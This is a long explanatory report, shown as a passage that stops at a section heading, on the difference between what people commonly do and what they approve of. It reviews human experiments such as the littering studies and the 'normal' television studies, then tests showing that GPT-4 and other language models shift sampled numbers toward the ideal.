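# When language models confuse what people typically do with what they ought to do

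## Descriptive norms, injunctive norms and the two ways of confusing them

Social scientists use the word "norm" for both what members of a group commonly do and what they approve or disapprove of. The two often coincide, and an everyday word like "normal" covers both, so people confuse them without noticing. Language models make similar mistakes. A model asked what people do can lean towards describing what they approve of, and a model trained on human choices can treat what is common as good. Developers and researchers now use these models to give advice, fill in surveys in place of people, and play the user in tests of other models. A model that is useful for one of these jobs may be misleading in another, depending on which kind of norm it follows.

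### One question in several versions

How many hours of television does a person watch in a day? For the United States there is a measured answer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) puts the average for 2025 at 2.6 hours. Interviewers telephoned about 6,100 people aged 15 and over and took each of them through the previous day, activity by activity. The average includes people who watched nothing, and it counts television only as a main activity, so a set left on during dinner adds nothing to it. (A government shutdown also cost the survey six weeks of diaries in the autumn, which the bureau made up for by giving more weight to diaries from later in the quarter.)

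People's answers depend on how the question is worded. In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe randomly assigned 92 online participants to one of three versions. The mean answer was 4.00 hours when participants guessed the average and 2.34 when they named the ideal. When they gave a "normal" amount, the mean was 3.03, between the other two.

People watch 2.6 hours, at least by the diary method. They think other people watch four, which looks too high by more than an hour, though the survey's strict way of counting and the years between the two studies may explain some of the difference. The ideal of 2.34 hours is the average of about thirty people's opinions and may not match any one of them. Someone who names two hours as ideal doesn't necessarily disapprove of a neighbour who watches three, because people usually approve of a range of amounts and the ideal is a single point in that range.

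None of these figures shows how much television is good for a person. To answer that, we would need to know how the hours spent watching affect sleep, work and time with other people, and how much each of those matters. A survey can collect opinions about how much each matters, but it can't establish whether those opinions are correct.

### The littering experiments

The standard definitions come from Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren's *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (1990). A descriptive norm is what people in a group commonly do, and an injunctive norm is what they approve or disapprove of. Cialdini and colleagues distinguished the two because they influence people for different reasons. People follow descriptive norms because what everyone does is probably sensible, and copying it saves them the trouble of working out what to do. They follow injunctive norms because others may reward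 them for complying or punish them for not complying. In both cases people act on the norm as they perceive it, and their perception can be wrong.

Their theory also predicts that when the two norms conflict, people follow whichever one they are thinking about at the time. Littering was a good test because almost everyone disapproves of it, and an experimenter can change how common it appears by scattering rubbish or clearing it away.

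The first experiment took place in a hospital parking garage. The 139 visitors returning to their cars found a large handbill under the windscreen wiper and no bin nearby. The researchers had either cleaned the floor or covered it with wrappers, cups and cigarette ends. On the way from the lift, each visitor met an actor who either dropped a handbill in plain view or walked past. On the littered floor, 41% of visitors dropped their own handbill, against 11% on the clean one. The gap was wider when the actor littered (54% against 6%) than when the actor walked past (32% against 14%).

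On the clean floor, seeing someone drop a handbill reduced littering from 14% to 6%, whereas simple copying would have increased it. Cialdini and colleagues reasoned that the falling handbill drew people's eyes to the floor, and a clean floor is evidence that nobody litters there. But the drop was not statistically significant, so they tested the effect twice more. Among 358 visitors on an amusement park path, littering fell from 18% when the path was clean to 10% when a single handbill lay on it, then rose to about 40% as handbills piled up. The initial drop was again small enough to be chance. In a women's dormitory with 484 residents, the single piece of litter was a hollowed-out watermelon rind, and this time the drop was clear. Littering was 10.7% on the clean floor, 3.6% with the rind alone and 26.7% with the rind among other rubbish.

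All of that concerns what people seem to do. The idea for a test of approval came by accident, when wind blew the litter in the garage into a neat line against a wall. It looked as though someone had swept up, and visitors almost stopped littering. Cialdini and colleagues then recreated this with 127 visitors. They littered the floor heavily and, half the time, swept the same litter into three large piles. After the actor dropped a handbill, 45% of visitors littered when the litter was scattered and 18% when it was in piles. When the actor only walked past, sweeping made almost no difference (33% and 29%).

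A final experiment used written messages instead of an actor. Drivers at a public library found one of five handbills on their cars. Of those whose handbill asked them not to litter, 10% threw it on the ground. The rate rose to 15% for a message about recycling, 18% for one about switching off lights, 22% for one about voting and 25% for one about visiting the local art museum, which appealed to no norm. The overall trend was significant, but the only significant difference between individual messages was between the littering and museum ones.

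The researchers could not check what people were attending to, and they concede that a single piece of litter may have reminded people that littering is frowned upon, rather than that it is rare, as intended. FORRT's *A focus theory of normative conduct*, an entry in an open-science group's atlas of replications, lists a 2021 replication by Bergquist and colleagues as mixed. People again littered less in clean places, but the single piece of litter had the opposite effect to the one first reported. The difference between clean and dirty places therefore looks solid, but the effect of a single piece of litter does not. Reminding people of what others approve of does not reliably improve behaviour either. In a trial at 440 communal waste areas in Vienna, described in *Implicit reminders of reputation and nature reduce littering more*, a picture of the injunctive norm led to more littering than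 in the control group.

### When behaviour and approval disagree

Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the right thing*, set the two norms against each other in the dictator game, in which one player gets a sum of money and decides how much, if any, to give to a second player, who has no say. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, note that gifts in this game tend to cluster around nothing and half the sum.

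Bicchieri and Xiao shifted the dictators' expectations of other dictators towards selfishness or fairness. They did this separately for what others would do and for what others thought one ought to do. When the two expectations conflicted, dictators' beliefs about what others would do predicted their own choices. Beliefs about what others thought right had no significant effect once the first kind of belief was taken into account. Bicchieri and Xiao have in mind places with systemic corruption, where a person can know that everyone condemns bribes and still pay one because everyone else does.

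*Social Norms*, a textbook chapter by Verdugo-Lauterio, Degollado-Cohen and colleagues, cites a 2023 meta-analysis of 572 articles from 56 countries in which descriptive and injunctive norms had similar influence on environmental behaviour. It would therefore be a stretch to conclude that what people do always has more influence than what they approve of. But the game does show that the two can differ, and that when they do, approval can be a poor guide to what people will do.

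A different problem is that people can take a plain statement of the average as advice, as a field experiment on household electricity showed. *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (Schultz, Nolan and colleagues, 2007) describes how researchers read the meters of 290 households in San Marcos, California, and hung notes on their doors. Each note gave the household's own daily use, the neighbourhood average and some tips for saving energy. The researchers also drew a face on half of the notes, happy if the household had used less than average and sad if it had used more. The table gives mean daily use in kilowatt-hours before the first note and in the week after it.

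| Household | Note | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | Average only | 21.47 | 20.25 | −1.22 |
| Above average | Average and sad face | 20.63 | 18.91 | −1.72 |
| Below average | Average only | 10.38 | 11.27 | +0.89 |
| Below average | Average and happy face | 10.34 | 10.58 | +0.24 |

Heavy users cut back, as intended. Light users who learned only the average used more, which Schultz and colleagues call a boomerang effect. Among light users whose note also had a happy face, the increase was indistinguishable from zero. The difference between the two groups of light users persisted in the final reading, three weeks after the second note.

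One weakness of the design is that every household got a note. Some of the "light users" had probably just used less than usual for a fortnight, and their consumption would have risen again without a note. That rise should be about the same with and without the face, because chance decided who got one. The gap between +0.89 and +0.24 is therefore the fair measure of the face's effect, but the paper's main tests compare each group with its own starting point. The boomerang effect is probably real but smaller than 0.89.

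### Behaviour, approval and rightness

A household that receives a happy face from a university research team for low consumption learns that somebody approves, but not whether low consumption is good. The difference is easy to overlook. Even Cialdini and colleagues sometimes describe injunctive norms as specifying what ought to be done, which can sound like a moral claim, although their definition mentions only approval.

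Scharding and Warren (2023), in *When Are Norms Prescriptive?*, criticize business ethics research for routinely confusing what people do, what they approve of and what they ought to do. One of their examples is a British experiment with letters to people who were late paying tax. One version stated that nine out of ten people pay on time, which describes behaviour. Another stated that nine out of ten people agree that everyone should pay on time, which describes approval. Neither gave a reason why anyone ought to pay. One such reason would be that taxes fund services the late payer also uses, and it is unfair to leave the cost to others. Whether that argument is good doesn't depend on what most people do or think.

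Whether a group approves of something is a descriptive fact. Approval feels closer to rightness than behaviour does because it is an opinion about right and wrong, but a pollster with no moral views can still measure it by counting, and will get different results in different countries and decades. A pollster in a slaveholding society might have correctly reported that most free citizens approved of slavery, and that report would not have been a defence of slavery.

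Philosophers call the underlying point the is-ought gap and usually trace it to David Hume. Statements about what is the case don't imply a statement about what ought to be unless the premises already include an "ought". Suppose people watch 2.6 hours of television on average and most of them think 2.34 would be best. These facts don't imply how much anyone should watch unless we add a premise such as "people should do what most people think best", which is itself an "ought" that needs defending.

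Not everyone accepts that there is a sharp line between describing and evaluating. Words like "cruel" both describe an act and condemn it, and some philosophers argue that social scientists cannot describe anything without making value judgements. Scharding and Warren discuss both objections and are unconvinced. In their encyclopedia entry *Normativity*, Schmidt and Rakoczy (2024) treat it as an open question whether "ought" reduces to facts about what people and societies prefer. Someone who believes that rightness is simply a group's approval can deliberately treat the two as the same, but that is a philosophical position that needs an argument, and a chatbot that moves from "most people approve" to "this is right" in the middle of a sentence has not given one.

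Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. Scharding and Warren use "descriptive norms" for both what people do and what they approve of, and reserve "prescriptive" for standards with an independent justification. Bear and Knobe use "prescriptive" for whatever their participants consider ideal. In this report, "descriptive norm" refers only to what people commonly do, and "injunctive norm" only to what they approve or disapprove of. Neither term implies that what people do or approve of is right.

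### The two errors

A model makes the idealising error when it reports or simulates approved behaviour after being asked what people actually do. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much television the average American watches a day, and it replies about an hour and a half, since most people try to balance screen time with exercise and family. (This reply and the next are invented for illustration.) The measured figure is 2.6 hours, so the chatbot has described people as better behaved than they are. It could also make this error without giving a number, for example if a researcher told it to play a taxpayer who habitually pays late and it paid every bill on time.

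The common-is-good error runs the opposite way, treating common or familiar behaviour as evidence that it is good or wanted. Suppose a person says they watch half an hour of television a day and asks whether that is a healthy amount. The chatbot replies that the national average is 2.6 hours, so they have plenty of room to watch more. The figure is right, but the advice doesn't follow from it. The light electricity users in San Marcos acted as if they had reasoned the same way.

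People make this second mistake even about invented behaviours. Scharding and Warren describe experiments by Eriksson and colleagues (2015), who told participants that made-up behaviours called "phooshing" and "quining" were either common or socially desirable. In both cases, participants inferred that the behaviours were morally appropriate. This inference is partly defensible, because participants had nothing else to go on and popularity is sometimes a clue that an activity is at least harmless. But it is a weak clue, and any knowledge of what phooshing does to people ought to outweigh it.

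A single wrong answer doesn't prove that a model has made either error. The model may lack the correct figure or have learned a popular misconception. The answer "four hours", for example, matches what Bear and Knobe's participants said, but it is further from the ideal than the diary figure is. To show that a model idealises, a researcher needs to find that its errors lean towards the ideal across many questions, preferably including some, such as hours of exercise, where people think the ideal is higher than the average. Wording also matters, because an answer between the average and the ideal may not be a mistake if the user asks for a "normal" amount.

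### How a language model comes to answer questions

A language model starts out as a base model, which is trained only to predict text. Developers collect an enormous amount of writing and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. After trillions of such steps, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it isn't yet a good assistant. Given a question, it may answer, or it may produce five more questions, because people also write lists of questions.

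The training material is also writing, not a log of what people did all day. A base model learns about television from articles, jokes, parenting advice, complaints and the occasional table of statistics.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Typically, developers first train it on instructions paired with good responses. Then the model writes two or more responses to the same request, and a person or another model records which is better. People can't judge every response the model writes, so developers use this preference data to train a second system, the reward model, to score responses to requests. Its training pushes the score of the preferred response above that of the rejected one. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and further training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

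Some methods adjust the language model directly from the preference data, without a separate reward model, and in areas like mathematics an automatic check can replace the judge. Many papers call the resulting model an "aligned model", but "post-trained model" is safer because it describes what the developers did without implying that it worked.

A preference record usually contains two replies and a judge's choice between them, but no reason for the choice. Suppose a judge compares two replies to the television question. One gives only the figure of 2.6 hours, and the other gives an hour and a half and adds a friendly remark about balance. The judge may pick the second because of its tone, without checking the number. From that one comparison, the reward model can't tell whether to reward the tone or the lower number, and a language model trained on its scores may learn both.

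## How people mix the average and the ideal when they judge what is normal

When Bear and Knobe asked about television, the amount people judged normal lay between the average and the ideal. Television was one of twenty topics in that experiment, and three more experiments followed.

### Normal amounts of twenty things

Bear and Knobe picked topics where they expected people's averages and ideals to differ. The table gives the mean answers for seven of the topics.

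| Topic | Average | Normal | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of exercise a week | 5.37 | 6.77 | 7.31 |
| Lies told a week | 24.25 | 8.43 | 2.75 |
| Times checking a phone a day | 45.33 | 37.17 | 13.12 |
| Percentage of students who cheat on an exam | 34.64 | 15.97 | 3.50 |
| Percentage of middle school students bullied | 27.59 | 27.26 | 2.31 |
| Books read a year | 10.07 | 9.90 | 26.15 |
| Minutes a doctor runs late | 17.78 | 18.47 | 3.97 |

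People judge the normal amount of exercise to be above the average because they think more exercise would be better. For lying, phone-checking and cheating, they judge the normal amount to be below the average. The last three topics barely show this pattern, if at all. Participants put the normal share of bullied students at 27%, almost exactly their estimate of the average, although their ideal was about 2%.

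Bear and Knobe tested the pattern across all twenty topics with a regression, which estimates how much the averages and the ideals each help predict the normal amounts. They took logarithms first, because calories run into the thousands and computer crashes stay below five. The average had a weight of 0.70 and the ideal a weight of 0.33, both clearly above zero. The average alone accounted for 93% of the variation between topics, and adding the ideal raised this to 96%. That three-point gain matters more than it may seem to, because much of the 93% only reflects people naming bigger numbers for calories than for crashes.

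An earlier conference paper, Bear and Knobe's *Folk Judgments of Normality* (2015), expresses the same idea as a formula:

normal = b × ideal + (1 − b) × average

The number b measures how far the amount people judge normal lies from the average (b = 0) toward the ideal (b = 1). Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.18 to 0.39, so the normal amount typically lies about a fifth to two fifths of the way to the ideal.

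The formula held for 14 of the 20 topics (70%), where the normal amount lay between the average and the ideal. Bear and Knobe compare this with a chance rate of one third, which seems too lenient. Someone who took "normal" to mean "average" and guessed with some error would land on the ideal's side of the average about half the time. A fairer test would therefore expect ten of the 20 normal amounts on that side by chance. There were 15, which is only just significant. The regression is better evidence of the ideal's influence. When the researchers repeated the experiment with more people, three of the six exceptions recurred. They concluded that something besides the average and the ideal must affect what people call normal, perhaps their idea of the most common amount.

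### Large amounts, typical grandmothers and an invented tool

These results might reflect a quirk of the word "normal", so Bear and Knobe looked for the same mixture without using it. In their second experiment, 101 new participants read that a person watches a certain number of hours of television a day and rated whether that number was small or large. From the ratings, the researchers estimated that people stop calling the amount small and start calling it large at 3.83 hours. Four hours, which participants think is average, therefore counts as a slightly large amount.

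The ideal had a weak effect across the topics, with a weight of 0.04 against 0.97 for the average. The amounts in the questions ranged from half to one and a half times the average, which may have kept the estimates close to it. The 2015 paper used amounts spread around both the average and the ideal. There the ideal's weight was 0.23, and the turning point for television fell to 3.15 hours. But those amounts could have pulled the estimates towards the ideal, so its true weight is probably between 0.04 and 0.23.

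The third experiment was about prototypes, the examples that people consider most typical of a category. A robin is a more typical bird than an emu. Bear and Knobe wrote short descriptions of six examples from each of eight categories, such as dogs, salads and grandmothers, and recruited 542 participants. Some rated how average each example was and some how ideal. Others rated whether it was a "good", "paradigmatic" or "prototypical" example, and the researchers combined these three ratings into one score. In predicting that score, the average had a weight of 0.52 and the ideal 0.39. The ideal made a large difference this time. Averageness alone explained half the variation in the scores, and the two together explained 87%.

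Participants rated a grandmother who bakes, reads and is occasionally grumpy as the most average. They rated a sweeter one, who knits and tells stories, as less average but a better example of a grandmother. That second result comes from a combined score, which is a little misleading here because it includes ratings of how "good" an example she is, and the word invites people to judge quality. On "prototypical" alone, the two grandmothers score about the same, at 5.45 and 5.50 out of 7. The word "good" doesn't explain every case, though. Participants thought a popular, inspiring teacher and a boring one who makes up answers were about equally average (3.77 and 3.48), yet they rated the popular one as clearly more prototypical (4.67 against 3.29). Landscapers similarly see taller, less weedy trees as more typical, according to a research review in Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo's *How "is" shapes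 "ought" for folk-biological concepts* (2022).

The evidence so far was only correlational, so for the last experiment Bear and Knobe invented a hunting tool called a "stagnar" to control both what was usual and what was good. They showed 302 participants a hundred stagnars of different lengths, one per second, each with a letter grade for how well it worked. The usual length and the length that earned an A varied between participants. Afterwards, some participants adjusted a slider to show a normal stagnar, and others adjusted it to show an average one.

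| Participants set the slider to | Weight of the actual average | Weight of the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| A normal stagnar | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| An average stagnar | 0.50 | −0.17 |

The grades therefore changed what people called normal without pulling their idea of the average towards the ideal. If anything, participants who set the average moved it slightly away. This control condition matters for the versions of these experiments that researchers have since run on language models.

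Another 385 people saw the same kind of material and judged whether particular stagnars were large or small. The weights were 0.37 for the average and 0.21 for the ideal. Bear and Knobe report that they checked the data after 150 participants, found no significant effect of the ideal and then recruited more people. Doing this makes false positives more likely, but the final effect was about ten times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

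### The first number that comes to mind

In *What Comes to Mind?* (Bear, Bensinger and colleagues, 2018), a hundred people read phrases about everyday quantities and, instead of making a judgement, typed the first number that occurred to them, within five seconds if possible. Another hundred estimated averages or ideals. For television, the first numbers averaged 2.87 hours, between the estimated average of 3.38 and the ideal of 1.63. Across 40 topics, the average had a weight of 0.77 and the ideal 0.18, and the first number lay between the two for 26 topics.

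The wording may have contributed, because asking about hours of television "for a person to watch" sounds faintly like asking for a recommendation. That phrase appeared both in the question that had participants type the first number that came to mind and in the question about the ideal. The question about the average used "that a person watches".

A second experiment didn't have this problem. Its 400 participants learned about an invented hobby called "flubbing" and saw how many minutes each of 100 people had flubbed in the past week, with a health grade for each amount. Half the participants read that more flubbing is healthier, and the other half that anything beyond a few minutes a week is dangerous. Both groups saw the same amounts of flubbing, but the first number that came to mind averaged 60 minutes when flubbing was healthy and 34 when it was harmful.

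Because the researchers controlled how common and how healthy each amount was, they could also test how people combine the two. People might add frequency and goodness, so that a high value on one can make up for a low value on the other. Or they might multiply them, so that a very low value on either keeps the amount from coming to mind. In an invented example, one amount scores 0.50 for frequency and 0.05 for goodness, and another scores 0.25 and 0.30. With equal weights, both sums are 0.55. The products are 0.025 and 0.075, so if people multiply, the second amount should come to mind three times as often. The product fitted participants' answers much better, even though the sum had two more adjustable parameters.

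To test whether any extra information would have had this effect, even if it wasn't about goodness, Bear and colleagues ran a follow-up with 101 people. They compared the health grades with an unimportant fact, the altitude at which people flubbed. The first number averaged 35 minutes with the health information and 41 with the altitudes. The difference is in the expected direction but only modestly significant.

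Bear and colleagues suggest that mixing the average and the ideal is useful. A person with a free afternoon has time to consider only a few of the things they could do. There is little point in considering a trip to the moon, which people almost never take, or a bank robbery, which is a terrible idea. A mind that multiplies how common an option is by how good it is would leave out both and focus on options that are reasonably common and reasonably good.

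Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), in *How we know what not to think*, reviewed work from across the cognitive sciences and found that the actions people consider by default are both likely and generally valuable. Morris and colleagues ran nine experiments with 3,972 US residents to find out how people narrow a vast number of options to a few. People first thought of actions that had worked well in the past, even when past success had no bearing on the current choice, and only then compared those few carefully. If the mind stores a rough value for each option and uses it automatically, that could explain why the ideal affects the number someone types even when they have nothing to decide.

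Nautilus' *Why Did That Come to Mind?* (2023) describes research by Tracey Mills and colleagues, who argue that relevance to the category matters more than value. They asked people to imagine taking children who are frightened of large animals to a zoo, with time to see only one animal. Participants still thought first of large, dangerous animals and then settled on something cute. A stored value would also produce this result, because on most zoo trips people want to see the lions.

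### From common to good

In these experiments, people's ideas of what is good affected what they called normal or thought of first. People's ideas of what is common also affect what they judge to be good, which resembles the common-is-good error. Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas (2015), who ran the "phooshing" and "quining" experiments, began with an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words when two ideas share a response key. They found a strong association between "common" and "moral". In later experiments, participants inferred how approved a behaviour was from how common it was, and vice versa, and tended to confuse the two when recalling information. Learning how common a behaviour was also changed their own moral judgements.

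Lindström, Jangard and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*, found that the commonness of a behaviour consistently influenced how moral people judged it to be. This held for both selfish and generous behaviour. In Karolinska Institutet's 2017 announcement of the study, Lindström suggests that the heuristic could help explain why moral attitudes change over time.

Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024), in *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, measured people's beliefs before and after telling them that either 20% or 80% of people do something. Across six studies with 2,671 participants, people rated the behaviour as more approved of and more moral after seeing the high figure, and less so after seeing the low one. The high figure had the larger effect. Participants changed their beliefs more for fairness and social conventions than for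 harmful acts or personal preferences, which suggests that people don't think the majority can settle every moral question. The studies used a small set of scenarios and online volunteers.

Survey data suggest that the link is widespread. *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* draws on answers from more than 35,000 people in 31 countries, who rated eight questionable behaviours, such as cheating on taxes and having casual sex, on how frequent and how justified they are. The two ratings tended to rise together, both across people judging the same behaviour and across the eight behaviours judged by the same person. But a survey can't establish which rating influences the other, since minor offences may be more common because people think they are minor.

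Tworek and Cimpian (2016) offer an explanation of how people get from "is" to "ought". Most of us would say that people give roses on Valentine's Day because roses are beautiful. Tworek and Cimpian attribute the custom mainly to sellers' need for a flower that they could import in bulk from countries where February is milder. People favour explanations based on a thing's own qualities because those qualities come to mind first. Such an explanation makes the custom seem natural, even inevitable, so people easily conclude that they ought to give roses.

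In Tworek and Cimpian's first study, 122 adults read factual news items about common American habits, including one reporting that 94% of Americans eat pizza, and rated whether things should be that way. People who preferred explanations based on a thing's own qualities were also more likely to approve of the habits. The correlation was 0.30, and it persisted after the researchers controlled for education, reasoning ability, political views and belief in a just world.

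Later experiments tested whether changing people's explanation for a practice would change their approval of it. In one, described by the University of Illinois News Bureau, adults read that paper money is rectangular because of a historical accident, or that people give flowers on Valentine's Day because of florists' marketing. They became less likely to think that the current practice is good. Children reacted similarly when they heard that brides wear white because a popular queen once did and others copied her, according to the researchers' article in The Conversation.

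Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo make a related argument about animals. Most zebras have stripes, but concluding that a zebra should have them takes a further premise. In their view, people supply that premise by assuming that stripes are useful, for example as camouflage. The fact that a feature is common is often not enough for people to think an animal should have it. People think something is wrong with a dog that never barks, but not with a dog that has no collar, although plenty of dogs wear one.

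Both accounts describe people who reason, often badly, from a fact to a value. Bear and Knobe suggest that this inference may not be necessary. Young children who learn that a group always eats orange berries conclude that a member would be wrong to eat another kind, whereas adults show this tendency much less, if at all. Perhaps the children store only that orange berries are "normal" for the group, and that idea already contains some approval. Bear and Knobe offer this explanation as a conjecture, and their experiments don't test it.

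### Whether the mixture is a confusion

A simpler account is that "normal" has two senses. In *The Average Isn't Normal*, Cowles and Knobe trace how they separated. For nineteenth-century physicians, the body's normal state was the healthy one. By 1900 the word could also mean merely average, and in 1920 the statistician Karl Pearson worried that the name "normal curve" led people to think all other distributions were abnormal. A patient who asks a doctor "Is this normal?" still mostly wants to know whether to worry.

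If some participants take "normal" to mean the average and others take it to mean the ideal, the group's mean will fall between the two even if no individual blends them. The first experiment can't rule this out because its results are group means, and the stagnar experiment can't either. Suppose half the participants set the slider to the average and half to the ideal, and all missed slightly, equally often in each direction. About half the answers would then fall between the two lengths, a quarter beyond the average and a quarter beyond the ideal, which is close to the actual shares of 47%, 27% and 26%. Participants who each blended the two and made larger errors could also have produced these shares.

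The two-senses account also fits the evidence that adults can separate the average from the ideal when the question calls for it. Participants put average television viewing at four hours, well away from their ideal, and their slider settings for an average stagnar didn't shift towards the best one. *The Development of the "First Thing That Comes to Mind"* (Kominsky, Knobe and Bonawitz, 2025) compared the first thing people thought of with their predictions about a random sample. When the information had a positive focus, the ideal influenced first thoughts at every age, but it influenced predictions only among six- and seven-year-olds. When the focus was negative, the ideal influenced neither, even in adults.

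Other findings are harder to explain by two senses of a word. "Large" may also be ambiguous, since it can mean larger than usual or larger than is useful. But participants in the flubbing study were asked only for the first number that came to mind, and that request contains no ambiguous word. If some of them had used only frequency and others only goodness, their combined answers would have followed the sum of the two, but the product fitted better. Ambiguity also doesn't explain why Eriksson and colleagues' participants mixed up what was common and what was approved when they recalled it, or why a figure of 80% changed people's moral judgements.

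The ideal may also affect estimates of the average. After giving their first number, the flubbing participants estimated the average they had seen. Those who thought flubbing was healthy put it at 49 minutes and those who thought it harmful at 41, although both groups had seen the same amounts. Bear and colleagues report no test of that gap, and participants may have stayed close to the number they had just typed. Still, the gap points the opposite way from the stagnar result, so adults may not always keep their estimates of the average free of the ideal.

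Whether this mixing is an error depends on the question. Someone who says that three hours of television is normal has not made a factual mistake, and there is no correct first number to think of. Cowles and Knobe argue that people ordinarily think with the mixed idea, and that the value-free average is a specialised tool that became standard in science only during the nineteenth century. They may be right, but some tasks need the value-free average. A broadcaster estimating how many people will see an advertisement needs to know what viewers actually watch, so an answer shifted towards the ideal would be wrong.

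If 80% of people do something, it is reasonable to conclude that many people approve of it, since people tend to avoid doing what they condemn. The figure is much weaker evidence that the behaviour is moral. Deutchman and colleagues' participants changed their beliefs about what others consider moral more than their own moral views, as a careful reasoner would, but their own views changed too.

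## Tests of the same mixture in language models

In *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025), Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues adapted several of these experiments for GPT-4 (2023) and other models from about the same time. They argue that when a model picks one value out of many, its choice shifts from the average towards the ideal, as people's choices do. An earlier draft, *Exploring Value Biases* (2024), used partly different prompts, and some of its odder numbers remain in the published appendix.

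### Three prompts and a formula

For each quantity, or "concept" C, the model gets three prompts in separate conversations. One asks for the average, such as the average number of hours of television a person watches in a day, and the reply is A(C). Another asks for the ideal number, I(C). The third asks for the first number that comes to mind and adds that there is no correct answer. That reply is the sample, S(C). The shift is

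α = (A − S) × sign(A − I)

where the sign is +1 if the average is above the ideal and −1 if it is below. This makes α positive whenever the sample falls on the ideal's side of the average. Dividing by the distance between the average and the ideal gives a normalised shift that can be compared across concepts:

α̂ = α / |A − I|

Like b in Bear and Knobe's formula, α̂ is 0 at the average and 1 at the ideal.

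Take loads of laundry in a week. GPT-4 put the average at 2.06 and the ideal at 3.15, and its samples averaged 4.10. The ideal is above the average, so the sign is −1 and α = (2.06 − 4.10) × (−1) = 2.04. The average and the ideal are 1.09 apart, which makes α̂ 1.87. The sample went well past the ideal. For television the three numbers were 3.36, 1.85 and 3.25, so α is 0.11 and α̂ only 0.07. (The 2024 draft gives 0.92 for television, apparently because it measured from the ideal instead of the average.)

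### A hobby called glubbing

The best evidence comes from an experiment with an invented hobby called "glubbing". Each prompt described the hobby and listed the weekly glubbing hours of 100 people, in a bell curve around 45, with a grade for each amount. In one condition, doctors recommended as much glubbing as possible and the highest amounts earned an A+. In the other, doctors warned against it and the lowest amounts earned an A+. GPT-4 then either reported the average or picked a number. The researchers ran each version a hundred times.

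GPT-4 correctly reported an average of about 45 in both conditions. But the numbers it picked averaged 46.7 when more glubbing was better and 36.5 when less was better. When the grades peaked near the average, its picks also stayed near the average. The draft also describes a control in which the researchers assigned the grades at random, and the picks did not shift significantly. Bear and Knobe found the same pattern with stagnars. GPT-4's shift is smaller than that of people, whose first numbers for "flubbing" averaged 60 and 34.

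When a prompt asks for the first number that comes to mind, a shift in that number is hardly a mistake. But Sivaprasad and colleagues also told GPT-4 to make sure that the sample followed the distribution, and its picks still averaged 47.8 when more was better and 42.9 when less was better. When more was better, they also tried telling it not to go higher than likely values, and it averaged 47.0. When less was better, they told it not to go lower than likely values, and it averaged 40.4. These are small but clear cases of the idealising error, because the prompt asked for a number that represents what people do.

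Checking the samples afterwards didn't solve the problem, because the checker had the same bias as the sampler. The researchers had a model score how likely each sample was to belong to the distribution. Higher samples tended to get higher scores when glubbing was healthy (a correlation of 0.22), and lower samples tended to get higher scores when it was harmful (−0.65).

Five other models took the same test. The table gives the mean number each one picked. All six reported averages between 44.5 and 45.3.

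| Model | Low is best | Middle is best | High is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (least random setting) | 36.0 | 44.4 | 46.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 37.3 | 44.9 | 46.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35.4 | 44.5 | 46.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 36.8 | 44.5 | 46.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 46.9 | 43.8 | 54.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1 | 44.2 | 54.0 |

Every model picked numbers 7 to 11 hours higher when high amounts were best than when low amounts were best. But the two models from the French company Mistral don't fit the theory well, because they picked slightly higher numbers when low amounts were best than when middle amounts were best, and the theory predicts lower ones.

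### The unequal shifts

In GPT-4's main test, the low ideal moved the sample by about 8.5 hours and the high ideal by only 1.7. This difference may come from the amounts mentioned in the prompts rather than from warnings affecting models more than recommendations do. In the low-ideal prompt, doctors warn of serious health risks and say that a few minutes a week are safe, which gives the model an amount close to zero. In the high-ideal prompt, they recommend as much as possible and name no amount. The random-grade control counts somewhat against this explanation. If the doctors' words were enough on their own, they should have moved the samples even when the grades were random, assuming that the researchers kept those words in the prompt.

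A better reason for doubt is that the imbalance comes and goes. Across the ten wordings that the researchers tried without a warning against bias, the average shift is 3.1 hours down and 2.1 hours up, and for five of the ten the upward shift is the larger one. They also moved the whole distribution to higher numbers:

| Mean of the list | Sample, high is best | Sample, low is best |
|---|---|---|
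| 45 | 46 | 31 |
| 145 | 152 | 143 |
| 245 | 261 | 241 |
| 345 | 361 | 344 |
| 445 | 489 | 442 |
| 545 | 549 | 514 |

All twelve samples are on the expected side of the mean, but their distances from it range from 1 to 44, in no obvious order. Sivaprasad and colleagues call the effect remarkably consistent, which is true of its direction but not its size.

The direction also stayed the same when the researchers changed the story. They presented glubbing as good or bad for fitness, mental well-being, social skills, creativity and sleep, and replaced the word with invented ones like "snoffling" and "blorfing". The means and standard deviations for social skills and creativity are identical to two decimal places but the p-values differ, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

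### Five hundred real quantities

Glubbing is artificial, so the researchers also tested 500 real concepts from ten areas of life, including health, money, schools and international politics. GPT-4 again gave an average, an ideal and a sample for each. Of the 444 samples in the final count, 304 (68%) fell on the ideal's side of the average. If samples were equally likely to fall on either side, about 222 would be expected there, and a gap that large would almost never occur by chance.

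This result is more relevant to everyday use than the glubbing result, but it is much harder to interpret. With glubbing, the researchers knew the true average because they had made the list. Here A(C) is the average that GPT-4 reports. For television it reported 3.36 hours, well above the 2.6 in the American time diaries. If the diaries are right, GPT-4's sample of 3.25 hours is above the true average and the ideal of 1.85 is below it. This changes α from +0.11 to −0.65, meaning that the sample differs from the average in the direction away from the ideal. So α measures how a model's answers to three prompts relate to each other, and it can be positive even when the sample overstates the behaviour people disapprove of.

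### Most people are below average

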